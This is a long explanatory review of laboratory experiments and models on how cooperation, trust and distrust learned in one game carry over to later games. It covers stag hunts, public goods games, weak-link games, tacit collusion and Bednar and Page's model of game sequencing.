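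Groups that cooperated more over the 75 stag hunts chose higher numbers afterwards. Their members' choices in the first stag hunt did not predict those numbers, so the groups appear to have learned something from the hunts and not just to have started with more cooperative people. With only 12 groups, the link is not certain, and it falls slightly short of significance under a stricter test.

It is less clear whether they learned to play the equilibrium that is best for everyone, or more broadly to do what is best for everyone, equilibrium or not. A player following either principle would cooperate in a stag hunt, but only the broader one would lead them to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and Fehr's results fit the narrower principle, because their players cooperated in the stag hunt and then defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Peysakhovich and Rand's players were generous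 in the dictator game, which fits the broader one. People may learn either, depending on what they have practised.

Practice may also explain why Cooper and Van Huyck found carry-over between games that looked nothing alike, while Camerer and Knez found little after only renumbering the actions. Players who choose 7 five times in a row can succeed by remembering the number, but those who face 75 versions of a game, with the actions rearranged, need a rule that applies to all of them. One could test this by giving some groups varied stag hunts and others the same stag hunt 75 times, then comparing them in a new game.

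### Learning by analogy

People can also generalise too much. Cooper and Van Huyck had further groups play 42 of the number-choosing games with no stag hunts beforehand. The rank stayed the same for some groups and changed at random for others. Groups with a fixed rank improved, with their average choice rising from 4.27 in the first seven rounds to 5.16 in the last seven. Groups with a changing rank started at 4.22 and ended at 4.12.

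Players in the changing groups chose higher numbers when the rank was higher, but they adjusted less than they should have. They also chose higher numbers after a game that had produced a high number, and this effect was about as strong when the two games' ranks were far apart as when they were close.

The economist Philippe Jehiel's theory of analogy-based expectations describes this kind of mistake. In his model, players group situations into classes and expect others to behave in every situation as they behave on average across its class. Suppose everyone cooperates in the stag hunt with a temptation payoff of 15 and defects in the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 25, each played once with a stranger. A player who meets the two games equally often and puts them in one class will expect 50% of strangers to cooperate in either. Cooperating in this stag hunt is the better choice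 only if the player is more than two-thirds confident that the stranger will cooperate, so the player defects, even though everyone else is cooperating. If everyone reasons this way, cooperation in the stag hunt collapses.

If three quarters of the games are stag hunts, the pooled expectation is 75% and cooperation can survive. Players defect in the prisoner's dilemma in either case. This is a mix effect because the proportions of the two games determine the outcome.

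Players may instead learn from other games but give them less weight, as the economists Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart have modelled. Suppose that the same player has met each game ten times and counts each prisoner's dilemma as a fraction *s* of a stag hunt. The player then expects a share 10/(10 + 10*s*) of strangers to cooperate in the next stag hunt, which is above two thirds if *s* is less than a half. Setting *s* to 1 gives Jehiel's pooling, and setting it to 0 keeps the games separate. But if a player has met only the prisoner's dilemma and brings no other belief, even a very small *s* leads the player to expect that nobody will cooperate. A distant analogy could therefore strongly influence the opening moves of a new game and lose that influence as direct experience builds up.

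Cooper and Van Huyck similarly discount experience from other games, in a model where players learn about their own actions instead of other people's. Each action has an initial weight that grows whenever the action earns a payoff, and players choose each action in proportion to its weight. A payoff from a game with a different rank counts for only 1 − σ of its value, where σ measures how dissimilar the games seem. The model predicts that players in the changing groups will adjust too little to the rank, because high numbers that earned high payoffs at high ranks gain weight and are then chosen too often at low ranks.

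It can be difficult to tell whether people pool their beliefs or repeat their actions. *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment in which players sometimes saw only how opponents had behaved over two games combined. The results supported Jehiel's theory. In another experiment the paper cites, by Grimm and Mengel, both explanations fitted the data.

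Duffy and Fehr's players had no such trouble keeping a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma apart. One possible reason, suggested by Cooper and Van Huyck, is that a clear break after a long run of similar games may prompt people to think about how the games are alike and how they differ, whereas constant change may encourage them to follow a mechanical rule.

### What survives a change of partners

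In the experiments by Camerer and Knez and by Cooper and Van Huyck, players stayed with the same partner or group throughout. They knew the others had played the same games, so they had good reason to expect them to have learned the same lesson. Neither experiment shows that the lesson would carry over to strangers.

Engl and colleagues tested this directly with two public goods games played side by side. Enforcement in one game meant that anyone who gave less than a required minimum lost all income from that game for the round. Some groups had a minimum of 20 points, the full amount. Others voted in each round, and the lowest vote became the minimum. After 20 rounds, enforcement ended, and everyone played a single public goods game with the same group and then another with strangers. They had also played one with strangers at the start. The last column of the first three rows below shows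 contributions to strangers. The other rows show what players expected others to give and what they would give themselves, averaged over every possible level of giving by others. All figures are in points out of 20.

| Measure | Earlier enforcement | Before | After, same group | After, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | None | 11.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| | Imposed | 11.4 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| | Voted | 11.5 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
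| Expected from others | None | 11.9 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| | Imposed | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| | Voted | 11.4 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Willingness to match | None | 7.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| | Imposed | 8.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| | Voted | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

About half of the effect on contributions survived the change of group. Players who had voted on enforcement gave 5.1 points more than players who had never had enforcement when they were with their old group, and 2.7 points more when they were with strangers. For imposed enforcement, the gap fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, which is not statistically significant. Expectations followed much the same pattern, which would make sense if players had learned partly about their group and partly about people in general. The gap in willingness to match others shrank less, and after imposed enforcement it hardly shrank at all.

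These strangers came from the same session and had played under the same rules, so players could reasonably expect more of them after enforcement. The passive recipients in Peysakhovich and Rand's online experiment had no such history, so the extra generosity towards them is better evidence of a disposition that players carry from one setting to another.

### Beliefs or preferences

Enforcement affected both, but mostly by preventing a decline. Engl and colleagues also took measurements before the games, and players who experienced enforcement ended up about as willing to match others as they had been then, or slightly less so, while players without it became much less willing.

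Beliefs changed almost immediately. In the first round, players with an imposed minimum in one game expected others to give 12.4 points in the unregulated game, compared with 11.3 among players with no minimum in any game. The difference is borderline significant, but experience with the group cannot explain it, because no one had contributed yet.

Enforcement seems to have made people who were already willing to give something willing to give more, but it did not turn free riders into contributors. Among positive contributions to the unregulated game, the average was 15.6 points with imposed enforcement and 11.5 without. The share of contributions above zero was nearly the same, at 78% with enforcement and 76% without.

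Simple copying does not explain these results. When a group's voted minimum was between 0 and 20, players gave exactly that amount in the unregulated game only about 10% of the time. A general respect for rules does not explain the results either. In a separate task, players put each of 30 balls into one of two baskets, under a rule to use the one that paid half as much. Players who obeyed this rule more often did not show more carry-over from enforcement. There was some evidence that people who answer trick questions intuitively showed more carry-over, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts, but only when the minimum was imposed.

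In a follow-up, groups voted by majority for a minimum contribution of either 0 or 20, and they chose 20 in 93% of rounds. Contributions to the regulated game were about as high as under an imposed minimum, but contributions to the unregulated game rose by only 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 3.4 points when the minimum was imposed. This difference remains unexplained. Evidently, near-perfect cooperation in one game does not guarantee more cooperation in another, even with the same people.

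### Two games at once

If people play two games at the same time, their play in one may change because they have too much to think about. Bednar and colleagues tried to separate this mental load from carry-over. They had students play two games side by side for at least 200 rounds, with a different partner in each game, and compared them with students who played only one game.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma. Another, the self-interest game, was easy because the selfish action was always best for both players. In the remaining two games, a pair earned the most by taking turns being selfish. Taking turns earned each player an average of 9 points per round in one of these games and 7.5 in the other, while steady cooperation earned 7 in both.

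Mental load should make people fall back on a simple choice, such as always being selfish, especially when the other game is hard. Carry-over should push play towards whatever works in the other game. The self-interest game helps separate these explanations because it takes almost no thought but rewards selfishness. When students played it beside the prisoner's dilemma, both players were selfish in 46% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, compared with 23% when the other game gave a large reward for taking turns. If mental load were the cause, selfishness should have been more common beside the turn-taking game. However, with only six groups in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

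The game with a small reward for taking turns provides stronger evidence. Pairs cooperated steadily in 31% of its rounds when they were also playing a prisoner's dilemma, but in only 11% when they were also playing the game with a large reward for taking turns, a statistically significant difference. Trust in a particular person cannot explain this difference, since each player had a different partner in each game.

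Playing two games also seemed to add mental load. Excluding the self-interest game, pairs reached the outcome best for both in 54% of rounds when they played one game and 36% when they played two. Players also acted more selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma when it was paired with the game that had a small reward for taking turns, which Bednar and colleagues considered the hardest of the four.

Bednar and colleagues judged difficulty by entropy, a measure of how much outcomes vary. If *p* is the share of rounds that end in a given outcome, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the four possible outcomes. It is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. When students played each game on its own, the self-interest game scored 0.02, the prisoner's dilemma and the game with a large reward for taking turns both scored 1.68, and the game with a small reward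 for taking turns scored 1.98. Bednar and colleagues propose that games with low entropy influence games with high entropy more than the reverse.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of mental effort, though. A pair that takes turns perfectly is completely predictable but still scores 1. Students also spent the most time on the game with a large reward for taking turns, at 2.7 seconds a round, compared with 1.2 seconds for the game that was supposed to be harder.

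The proposed direction of influence does fit an experiment with quite different games. Savikhin and Sheremeta (2013), in *Simultaneous Decision-Making in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, combined a public goods game with a contest in which four players bid for a prize and a higher bid raised the chance of winning. A player who cared only about expected earnings would have bid 15 tokens if the others did the same, but people who played only the contest bid more than twice that. People who played both games bid significantly less, while their contributions to the public good did not change. The contest is harder to work out because a player has to consider both the other bids and the odds. Savikhin and Sheremeta suggest that players applied an approach from the easier public goods game to the contest.

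## How long does the effect last, and does distrust outlast trust?

In most of the experiments described so far, the later game began within minutes of the earlier one. People usually adjusted within a few rounds if the new incentives clearly opposed what they had learned. If the new game had several equilibria and the group stayed together, the effect could last for the rest of the session. Much less is known about whether it lasts for days or weeks, and most of the evidence on that concerns generosity, not trust. Distrust has not generally outlasted trust in the laboratory, though it had little chance to in most of the experiments.

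### The first rounds of a new game

In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand had 168 people each play 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short games. The chances of another round were the same as in Peysakhovich and Rand's laboratory experiments. Some sessions began with the long games and others with the short ones.

Trust seems to have briefly outlasted distrust, which disappeared at once. People who started with the long games cooperated 48% of the time in the last round before the switch and 40% in the first round after it. Their cooperation then declined over the next several games. Among people who played the long games second, cooperation jumped from 18% to 55% in a single round.

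However, people who began the session with short games started out just as cooperative in them as people who had come from the long games, and their cooperation also declined. Arechar and colleagues suggest that they were carrying over trust from daily life, where people usually expect to meet again. They also consider the simpler explanation that nothing carried over and people played more or less at random until they learned which choices earned more. They doubt this because people cooperated more in the long games than in the short ones from the first round, and because cooperation in the long games rose over time only when those games came second, though that rise was only marginally significant.

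Cooperation in the short games eventually fell lower among people who had played the long games first, perhaps because they saw from the contrast that cooperation could not last. People who played the long games second were more forgiving. They relied more on tit-for-tat and less on Grim, which never cooperates again after a defection. They may have seen how much they lost by failing to cooperate, or they may have resented defection less after defecting so often themselves.

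Everyone also played a dictator game at the beginning and end of the session. Average giving fell from 25.3 to 19.6 units out of 100 among people who played the long games first, and from 24.6 to 19.0 among the others. In this crossed design, the order of the games made no visible difference to people's generosity.

Arechar and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in giving. Bad experiences may affect people more than good ones, or the long games may not have been cooperative enough to create a habit. People cooperated in only about 55% of their decisions in the long games, less than in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment. Giving may also have fallen simply because people were playing a dictator game for the second time. A group that played it twice with no prisoner's dilemmas in between would have shown how much of the fall was due to repetition.

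### The rest of the session

High effort can survive the return of poor incentives. In Brandts and Cooper's *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), groups of four played a weak-link game as employees of a firm. Each employee chose to put in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort. Employees received 200 points, lost 5 for each hour they put in, and earned a bonus for each hour put in by the group's lowest-effort member. The bonus was 6 points per hour for the first ten rounds, and most groups fell to zero effort. For some groups, the experimenters then raised the bonus to 14 for ten rounds and cut it back to 6 for the last ten.

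With a bonus of 6, each employee earns 240 points if all four choose 40 hours, and 200 if all four choose 0. An employee who chooses 40 while someone else chooses 0 earns nothing, so choosing 40 over 0 makes sense only if the employee is more than five-sixths confident that all three others will choose 40, or about 94% sure of each if their choices are independent. The payoffs were the same in the first ten rounds and the last ten, so a group that behaved differently at the end must have been influenced by what happened in between.

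*Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) describes the ten groups whose bonus returned to 6. Eight had risen above zero effort by the end of the high-bonus period. Four of those eight then fell, and the other four finished at the level they had reached. Two of these last four stayed there throughout. In the other two, someone cut their effort at first, but the rest held steady and the group recovered. In the groups that fell, one employee's cut prompted others to follow.

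In the groups whose bonus returned to 6, average effort fell sharply, though not to its original level. Brandts and Cooper's summary that later cuts in incentives had little effect is therefore too strong for these groups. It fits the groups whose bonus fell only to 10, where average effort rose.

Collusion, in which sellers cooperate at their customers' expense, can also continue after the conversations that made it possible have ended. In the markets in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), four students acted as firms and set prices between 0 and 100. The firm with the lowest price sold to every customer at no cost to itself, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared the sales.

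Some groups of firms could exchange messages for 29 periods, then set prices without them for 24 more. Their average selling price was 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards. Firms that had not yet been able to talk averaged about 6. A control group that never talked also averaged about 6 in its second phase, so practice alone does not explain the high prices. But there were only six markets of each kind, and they varied so much that the gap between 67 and 6 is only borderline significant. Prices drifted down after the messages stopped, so the effect was already fading.

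High prices could be an equilibrium even without messages. Four colluding firms each get a quarter of the profit every period, while a firm that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of it once. If undercutting ends the collusion for good, colluding is worthwhile when the chance of another period is at least 3/4. Fonseca and Normann used a chance of 5/6 after the twentieth period. Talking helped the firms settle on a high price without changing which prices they could sustain, and their shared history then helped them keep the price high.

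The groups stayed the same throughout both experiments, so neither shows that people became more trusting in general. In *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, Chowdhury and Crede (2020) found that collusion continued after a cartel ended partly because prices tended to stay high and partly because firms had learned about their partners' characteristics and strategies. That knowledge would be little use with new partners.

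In an experiment reported in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018), 46 participants played an average of 20 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a randomly chosen partner. Before each game, a computer decided with equal probability whether defectors would be fined. In the later part of the session, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous game had a fine for defecting.

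Most of this effect came from how previous partners behaved. People whose last partner had cooperated were 13 points more likely to cooperate with the next one. After allowing for this, the earlier fine itself added only about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of a cooperative partner was still 11 points two games later but only 4 points after three. Since people played about 20 games in a quarter of an hour, most of the partner's effect faded within two or three minutes.

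A fine's effect on any one person was brief, but its effect on the whole group could last longer because people passed it on. People were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had faced a fine in the game before, whether or not they had faced one themselves at that point. A fine could therefore influence people who had never faced one. These estimates are rough because they come from only 325 decisions.

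### Days and weeks

Studies that bring people back to the laboratory can test whether experience still matters after a longer break. In the studies below, participants repeated the same tasks on each visit. None of these studies began with a game designed to teach trust or distrust, so they are only indirect evidence about how long carry-over lasts.

In *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), participants faced the same decisions on two visits, including how much windfall money to share with anonymous strangers and how much of their earnings to give to charity. They gave less on the second visit, but they cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating could also benefit them.

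McAuliffe and colleagues had used the social heuristics hypothesis to predict the fall in giving, reasoning that the first visit would teach people that neither generosity nor stinginess has consequences in the laboratory. Giving fell equally among men and women, which is evidence against the idea that only women are intuitively generous. One of the researchers acknowledges in *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* that participants may have formed a new habit or just thought harder the second time.

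In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) tested the same 40 people three times, four weeks apart. Each time, participants played eight versions of the dictator game with newly recruited recipients. Generous choices became less common, and by the third test pure selfishness could account for most decisions. Most of the people whose choices stayed the same had been selfish from the start.

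Distrust cannot easily explain this, because recipients made no choices and so could not let anyone down. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that people may feel less pressure over time to do what they think the experimenters want, or may feel that their earlier generosity entitles them to be selfish. The researchers also cite two studies in which average contributions to a public goods game stayed fairly stable over repeated tests. Giving to a passive stranger seems to decline more readily than cooperation with someone who can contribute in return.

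Cooperation can also stabilise after an initial decline. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 games of ten rounds each over 20 consecutive weekdays. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in the final round, and if everyone expects defection then, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier within a game, but this stopped after about a week, so a one-day experiment would have shown only the decline. Roughly 40% of players kept trying to sustain cooperation even when it cost them a significant amount.

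### Does trust carry over more easily?

Several experiments suggest that good experiences carry over more easily than bad ones. In *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games*, Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2011) combined a weak-link game, in which payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, with a median-effort game, in which they depend on the middle effort. Groups that had coordinated well in the median game did better when they moved to the weak-link game. This happened even when the groups' members changed, though the effect was weaker. Low effort in the weak-link game did not carry over to the median game. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cason, Samek and Sheremeta, 2010) also reported that cooperative play carried over when people played the games one after the other, but not at the same time.

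Chang found the same one-sided pattern in easy and hard prisoner's dilemmas, and Cheng and Zhao found it in continuous-time games. Brandts likewise concluded that moving groups up to high effort was easier than moving them back down.

However, these comparisons are biased towards finding that trust lasts longer, because earlier habits had more room to affect results in some of the later games than in others. In each of the first three experiments, people who had learned to cooperate moved to a hard game, where newcomers often failed. People who had learned not to cooperate moved to an easy one, where the incentives could quickly change their behaviour. In the median game, for example, one or two cautious players don't necessarily lower everyone's result.

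A fair test would put everyone in the same later game, where newcomers cooperate about half the time, so that trust could raise cooperation as much as distrust could lower it.

In Brandts's experiment, poor incentives in the first ten rounds left 38 groups at zero effort. After the bonus rose, their average minimum effort reached only about 23 hours out of 40 by the twentieth round. Groups that started with the higher bonus might have done no better, but the experiment had no such groups, so it cannot show how much the bad start held people back.

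Fonseca and Normann did have a suitable comparison for one kind of bad start, fierce competition before firms could talk. Four-firm markets that began this way reached an average price of 81 once the firms could talk, compared with 89 in markets where firms could talk from the beginning. The difference could easily be due to chance. Open conversation seems to have overcome most of the effect of the earlier competition.

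Other evidence suggests that bad experiences can carry over. Defection persisted in two of Duffy and Fehr's groups, and *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) gives direct evidence that bad examples spread from one task to another. Participants saw how another person had reported the result of a computerised dice roll, when a false report could earn more money. Those who saw a dishonest report were about 21 percentage points more likely to cheat in the same task than those who saw an honest one, and 20 points more likely to break the rules in a different task, judging which side of a screen had more dots. In a less similar task, where they could save time by crossing virtual red lights, the difference was only 6 points and not statistically significant.

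Goerg and colleagues also hired people to catalogue library books. Those who first recorded information from articles about celebrities' tax evasion were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to steal pens, but they worked just as hard as the others. So a bad example can affect other behavior, at least when that behavior is fairly similar. The laboratory comparison cannot show whether bad examples spread more easily than good ones, because it had no group that saw neither. Breaking a rule is also different from distrusting a partner, so these results may not apply to distrust.

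### How distrust can sustain itself

A player who never cooperates may never learn that others would have cooperated in return. Suppose a player who cooperates earns 15 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while the safe action always earns 10. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the player thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Players see only their own payoffs, so they learn nothing about the partner when they play safe.

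Now suppose that 80% of potential partners would cooperate, but one player thinks only half would. This player chooses the safe action, earns 10 every time and sees nothing that could correct the mistake. When all the players are in such a situation, game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium. What each player observes fits their beliefs, but they may be wrong about what they never observe.

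Mistaken trust is much easier to correct than mistaken distrust. Suppose a player expects 90% of partners to cooperate, and holds that belief as firmly as if nine of the last ten had done so. In fact, only 20% would. If one of the next five partners cooperates, the player's estimate falls to ten out of fifteen, or two-thirds, the threshold below which cooperating is no longer worthwhile. One more defection makes the player choose the safe action.

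Bad luck can also turn justified trust into lasting distrust. Even when 80% of partners would cooperate, some players will meet several defectors early on and stop cooperating. Good luck doesn't have the opposite effect on players who never try cooperation, because they never get to see it work. Over time, a growing share of players could end up choosing the safe action, even though most partners would still cooperate.

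After each round of a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, participants usually learned what their partner had done, even if they had defected themselves. Distrustful players therefore kept receiving evidence that could change their minds, which may be one reason distrust faded so quickly.

An employee who chose zero effort earned 200 points whatever the others did, so they could not tell from their earnings whether the others were willing to work. But the experimenters displayed everyone's effort after each round, and Brandts reports evidence that this information matters. When he and Cooper showed employees only the lowest effort in a related experiment, groups fell into the low-effort trap about as often but were much less likely to escape when the bonus rose.

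Seeing other people's choices does not always correct distrust, because players can provoke the behavior they fear. Someone who keeps defecting against a tit-for-tat player will see one cooperative move and then a series of defections. If they do not realise that the partner is retaliating, they will take those defections as proof that their suspicion was right.

Escape is also difficult when several people have to change together. Among Brandts's groups at zero effort, those in which only one employee responded strongly to the higher bonus reached an average minimum of 16 hours by the twentieth round, compared with 30 hours when all four did. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, firms that could talk still found it hard to restore full collusion once the price had fallen below 99. The chance of returning to 100 in the next period was 19% with two firms and 1% with eight.

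Enforcing cooperation may not restore trust either, because people cannot tell whether others cooperate willingly or only to avoid punishment. *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2024) examines early games, when participants still knew little about one another, and finds that people cooperated less after games with fines. Seeing a partner cooperate without a fine, rather than defect without one, raised later cooperation by 10%, while seeing a partner cooperate under a fine raised it by only 5%. This result is tentative because it depends on statistically separating what people learn about the group from their brief response to the last few partners, but it suggests that voluntary cooperation gives a distrustful player better evidence than enforced cooperation does.

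The persistent cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment provided such evidence, though they earned less by doing so. In Mao and colleagues' learning model, a large enough minority of persistent cooperators could permanently stop cooperation from unravelling among a self-interested majority.

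## When does the order matter, and not only the mix of games?

In Bednar and Page's model of carry-over, the order of a set of games matters only if three conditions hold: enough players begin a new game by copying what they did in an old one, some of the games reward trust and others caution, and this copying can change the outcome of at least one game. Otherwise, either only the mix of games matters or the past does not matter at all.

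The population that kept to tradition because of one earlier game was the simplest case of this model. A second version, about trust, better shows how a longer sequence can go wrong.

### Five games in two orders

A very large population plays a series of games, each for many rounds. In every game, a player chooses to trust or to play safe. The games differ only in a number θ. A higher θ raises the reward for mutual trust and lowers the reward for mutual caution.

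| | Other trusts | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | θ, θ | 2, 4 |
| Play safe | 4, 2 | 16 − θ, 16 − θ |

If θ is above 8, everyone does best when everyone trusts, and if it is below 8, when everyone plays safe. Bednar and Page call the better of the two outcomes efficient.

The rules are the same as in the game of tradition and innovation. A share γ (the cultural sway) of the players copy their play from the earlier game with the closest θ, and the rest start with the efficient action. Everyone then switches to whichever action earns more against this opening mixture. In the first game there is nothing to copy, so all players start with the efficient action.

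Let γ be 3/4, and suppose that the population has only ever played safe. It now meets a game in which trust is efficient. Three quarters of the players start safe and one quarter start by trusting, so the two actions earn on average:

- Safe: ¾(16 − θ) + ¼ × 4 = 13 − ¾θ
- Trust: ¾ × 2 + ¼θ = 1.5 + ¼θ

Trusting earns more than not trusting only if θ is above 11.5. In any game below that, the quarter of agents who trust do worse than their neighbours and stop trusting, although all would gain if the others trusted too.

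Now suppose that the population has only ever trusted, and meets a game in which playing safe is efficient. The proportions are reversed:

- Safe: ¼(16 − θ) + ¾ × 4 = 7 − ¼θ
- Trust: ¼ × 2 + ¾θ = 0.5 + ¾θ

Playing safe earns more only if θ is below 6.5.

Bednar and Page consider five games, with θ equal to 7, 9, 10, 11 and 14. Playing safe is efficient when θ is 7, and trust is efficient in the other four. If the games arrive in increasing order of θ, the population plays inefficiently in three of them.

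| Game (θ) | Closest earlier game | Safe earns at first | Trust earns at first | Final outcome | Payoff to each | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | – | – | Safe | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 7, safe | 6.25 | 3.75 | Safe | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 9, safe | 5.5 | 4 | Safe | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 10, safe | 4.75 | 4.25 | Safe | 5 | 11 |
| 14 | 11, safe | 2.5 | 5 | Trust | 14 | 14 |

The order 7, 14, 11, 10, 9 avoids all three mistakes. Game 14 comes second, and its reward for trust is large enough to overcome the precedent from game 7. Game 11 is closer to 14 than to 7, so the copiers trust there as well. They then follow the precedent from game 11 in game 10, and the precedent from game 10 in game 9. Over one round of each game, a player earns 53 points in this order and 41 in the rising order.

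Game 11 has to come between games 14 and 10. If game 10 came straight after game 14, it would be closer to game 7 than to game 14, so the population would play safe in it.

The two populations would also play a new game differently. If θ is 10.5, the closest precedents are games 10 and 11. The first population played safe in those games and the second trusted, so each will do the same again. Since both have played the same five games, the difference is an order effect in the strict sense.

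A population can also learn too much trust. If it starts with any game except 7, it trusts in all five, including game 7, where players then get 7 points each instead of 9. So it can get every game right only if it starts with game 7. With these payoffs, a player loses 2 points over the five games through misplaced trust, compared with 12 through misplaced caution in the rising order.

### Which games the past can change

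Bednar and Page call a game susceptible if its outcome depends on the games before it, and immune otherwise. When γ is 3/4, the games between 6.5 and 11.5 are susceptible.

The same arithmetic works for any γ. After a history of playing safe, a population learns to trust only if θ is above 4 + 10γ. After a history of trust, it learns to play safe only if θ is below 14 − 10γ. Once γ exceeds 0.4, a history of caution can therefore keep a population from learning to trust in a game where trust is efficient. A history of trust can prevent efficient caution only once γ exceeds 0.6. The threshold is lower for caution because an agent that trusts a cautious partner gets 2 points while the partner gets 4, so a mixed population tends to drift towards caution.

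Several laboratory experiments found the opposite pattern, but most of them gave cooperation more room to show itself.

The thresholds also help distinguish the effects of order from the effects of the mix. Suppose one population plays game 5 and then game 14, and another plays them in the reverse order. Both games are immune, so both populations end up playing safe in game 5 and trusting in game 14. If both then play game 9, which is slightly closer to game 5, both play safe, so the order makes no difference. The mix does matter, because a population that had played only game 14 would have trusted in game 9.

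If a population plays only games 9, 10 and 11, their order doesn't matter. All three are susceptible, but they all reward trust, so no precedent for caution can arise. If game 7 is added, the order does matter. Bednar and Page prove that, in their model, order matters for any set that contains at least one susceptible game and two games with different efficient actions.

They apply the idea to new democracies. The political scientists Linz and Stepan recommended holding national elections before regional ones, so that voters would get used to national parties. In Spain, national parties won most of the vote in early elections despite strong Basque and Catalan identities. Yugoslavia held regional elections first, ethnic parties rose, and the country broke up. In the model, the order of elections could have made this difference only if attachment to the regions was moderate. If it is strong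 enough, voters choose regional parties in regional elections whichever elections come first. Spain and Yugoslavia differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test this. A test would need a measure of how strongly each game influences behavior on its own.

### When the first game decides the rest

In the model, the whole sequence matters more as players copy the past more, but only up to a point. When γ is very high, the first game determines most of what follows, and the order of the later games matters less.

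Suppose γ is 0.95 and the population learns caution from the first game. It can now learn trust only from a game with θ above 13.5, compared with 11.5 before. Until such a game arrives, the population plays safe in every game. Each of these games becomes another precedent for caution, so when trust finally succeeds, most new games still have a cautious precedent close by.

Bednar and Page simulated long random sequences of the tradition-or-innovation game. After 1,000 games, they checked whether the dividing line between the two actions had moved in favour of the action learned in the first game. At low levels of cultural sway, the line had moved that way about twice as often as not. At the highest levels, the ratio approached seven to one.

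They call this initial game dependence and use path dependence only for cases where the later order still matters. Both are order effects, since putting a different game first changes the result. But rearranging the middle of a sequence will have little effect on a population if the first game has already determined the outcomes of most later games.

The first game's influence also depends on how clear its incentives are. A population that starts with game 7 and then plays game 14 will copy trust in any new game above 10.5, the midpoint between the two. If it starts with game 3 instead, the midpoint is 8.5, so it can go straight on to game 9 or 10 and still copy trust. A marginal first game does more damage than an extreme one because its precedent is copied in more of the games where the other action is better.

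### Bednar and Page's advice on sequencing

The main recommendation follows from these midpoints. A designer should begin with games of both kinds that have strong incentives, and leave the games that could lead to either outcome until last.

Alternating between the two kinds of game also helps. In another of Bednar and Page's examples, action A is efficient below 8 and action B above it, and games between 2 and 11 are susceptible. The order 4, 12, 7, 10, 9 produces the efficient outcome every time. The order 4, 12, 10, 9, 7 also starts with the extremes, but it puts all the B games before the second A game. The closest precedent for game 7 is then game 9, so the population wrongly plays B.

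Sometimes no order works. If the trust games were only 7, 9, 10 and 11, a population starting with 7 would never learn to trust, and one starting with any other game would trust in game 7 as well. Adding a more extreme game fixes this, as game 14 did above. The extra game may be useful only for establishing the missing behaviour.

Gradual change in one direction produces poor results in this model. If θ rises from 7 in small steps, the closest precedent is always the game from the previous step, so the population keeps playing safe until θ passes 11.5. Just before then, each player gets about 4.5 points when they could get 11.5. A sudden jump to 14 would have taught them to trust at once. If θ then fell slowly, they would keep trusting until it was almost back at 7, because their first game would then be the closest precedent again.

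The last piece of advice is to keep punishments weak when most players copy the past, because anyone who tries the new behaviour will mostly meet people who have not changed. In the trust game with γ at 3/4, raising the payoff of a disappointed truster from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold for trust from 11.5 to 10. Adding 2 points to the payoff for mutual trust lowers it only to 11, because early trusters seldom meet. Bednar and Page prove a related result for symmetric two-action games and conclude that strong rewards and weak punishments work best when cultural sway is high.

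This is consistent with the experiments in which fines for free-riding raised cooperation. Those fines fell on people who failed to cooperate, while the penalties in the model fall on anyone whose behaviour does not match their partner's, including the first people to cooperate.

All this advice depends on the copying rule. A designer would also need to know which action is efficient in each game and roughly how large γ is. When γ is below 0.4, every order of the five trust games gives the efficient outcome.

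### A check on Duffy and Fehr's groups

The model predicts that a group's opening mixture determines where it ends up. Duffy and Fehr's records for each group can be used to test this, because their groups of ten switched between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

Let p be the share of the others who cooperate and T the temptation payoff. A cooperator earns 20p on average, and a defector earns Tp + 10(1 − p). Cooperation therefore earns more if p is above 10/(30 − T). This threshold is one half in the easier stag hunt, where T is 10, and two thirds in the harder one, where T is 15.

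Groups played the easier stag hunt nine times in all. Opening cooperation ranged from 80% to 100%, well above the threshold, and average cooperation over all rounds ranged from 96% to 100%. The harder stag hunt is a more interesting test. The table uses Duffy and Fehr's numbers for the groups.

| Group | When it played | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | After the prisoner's dilemma | 80% | 89% |
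| 8 | After the prisoner's dilemma | 70% | 78% |
| 9 | After the prisoner's dilemma | 40% | 9% |
| 10 | After the prisoner's dilemma | 80% | 91% |
| 11 | At the start of the session | 70% | 24% |
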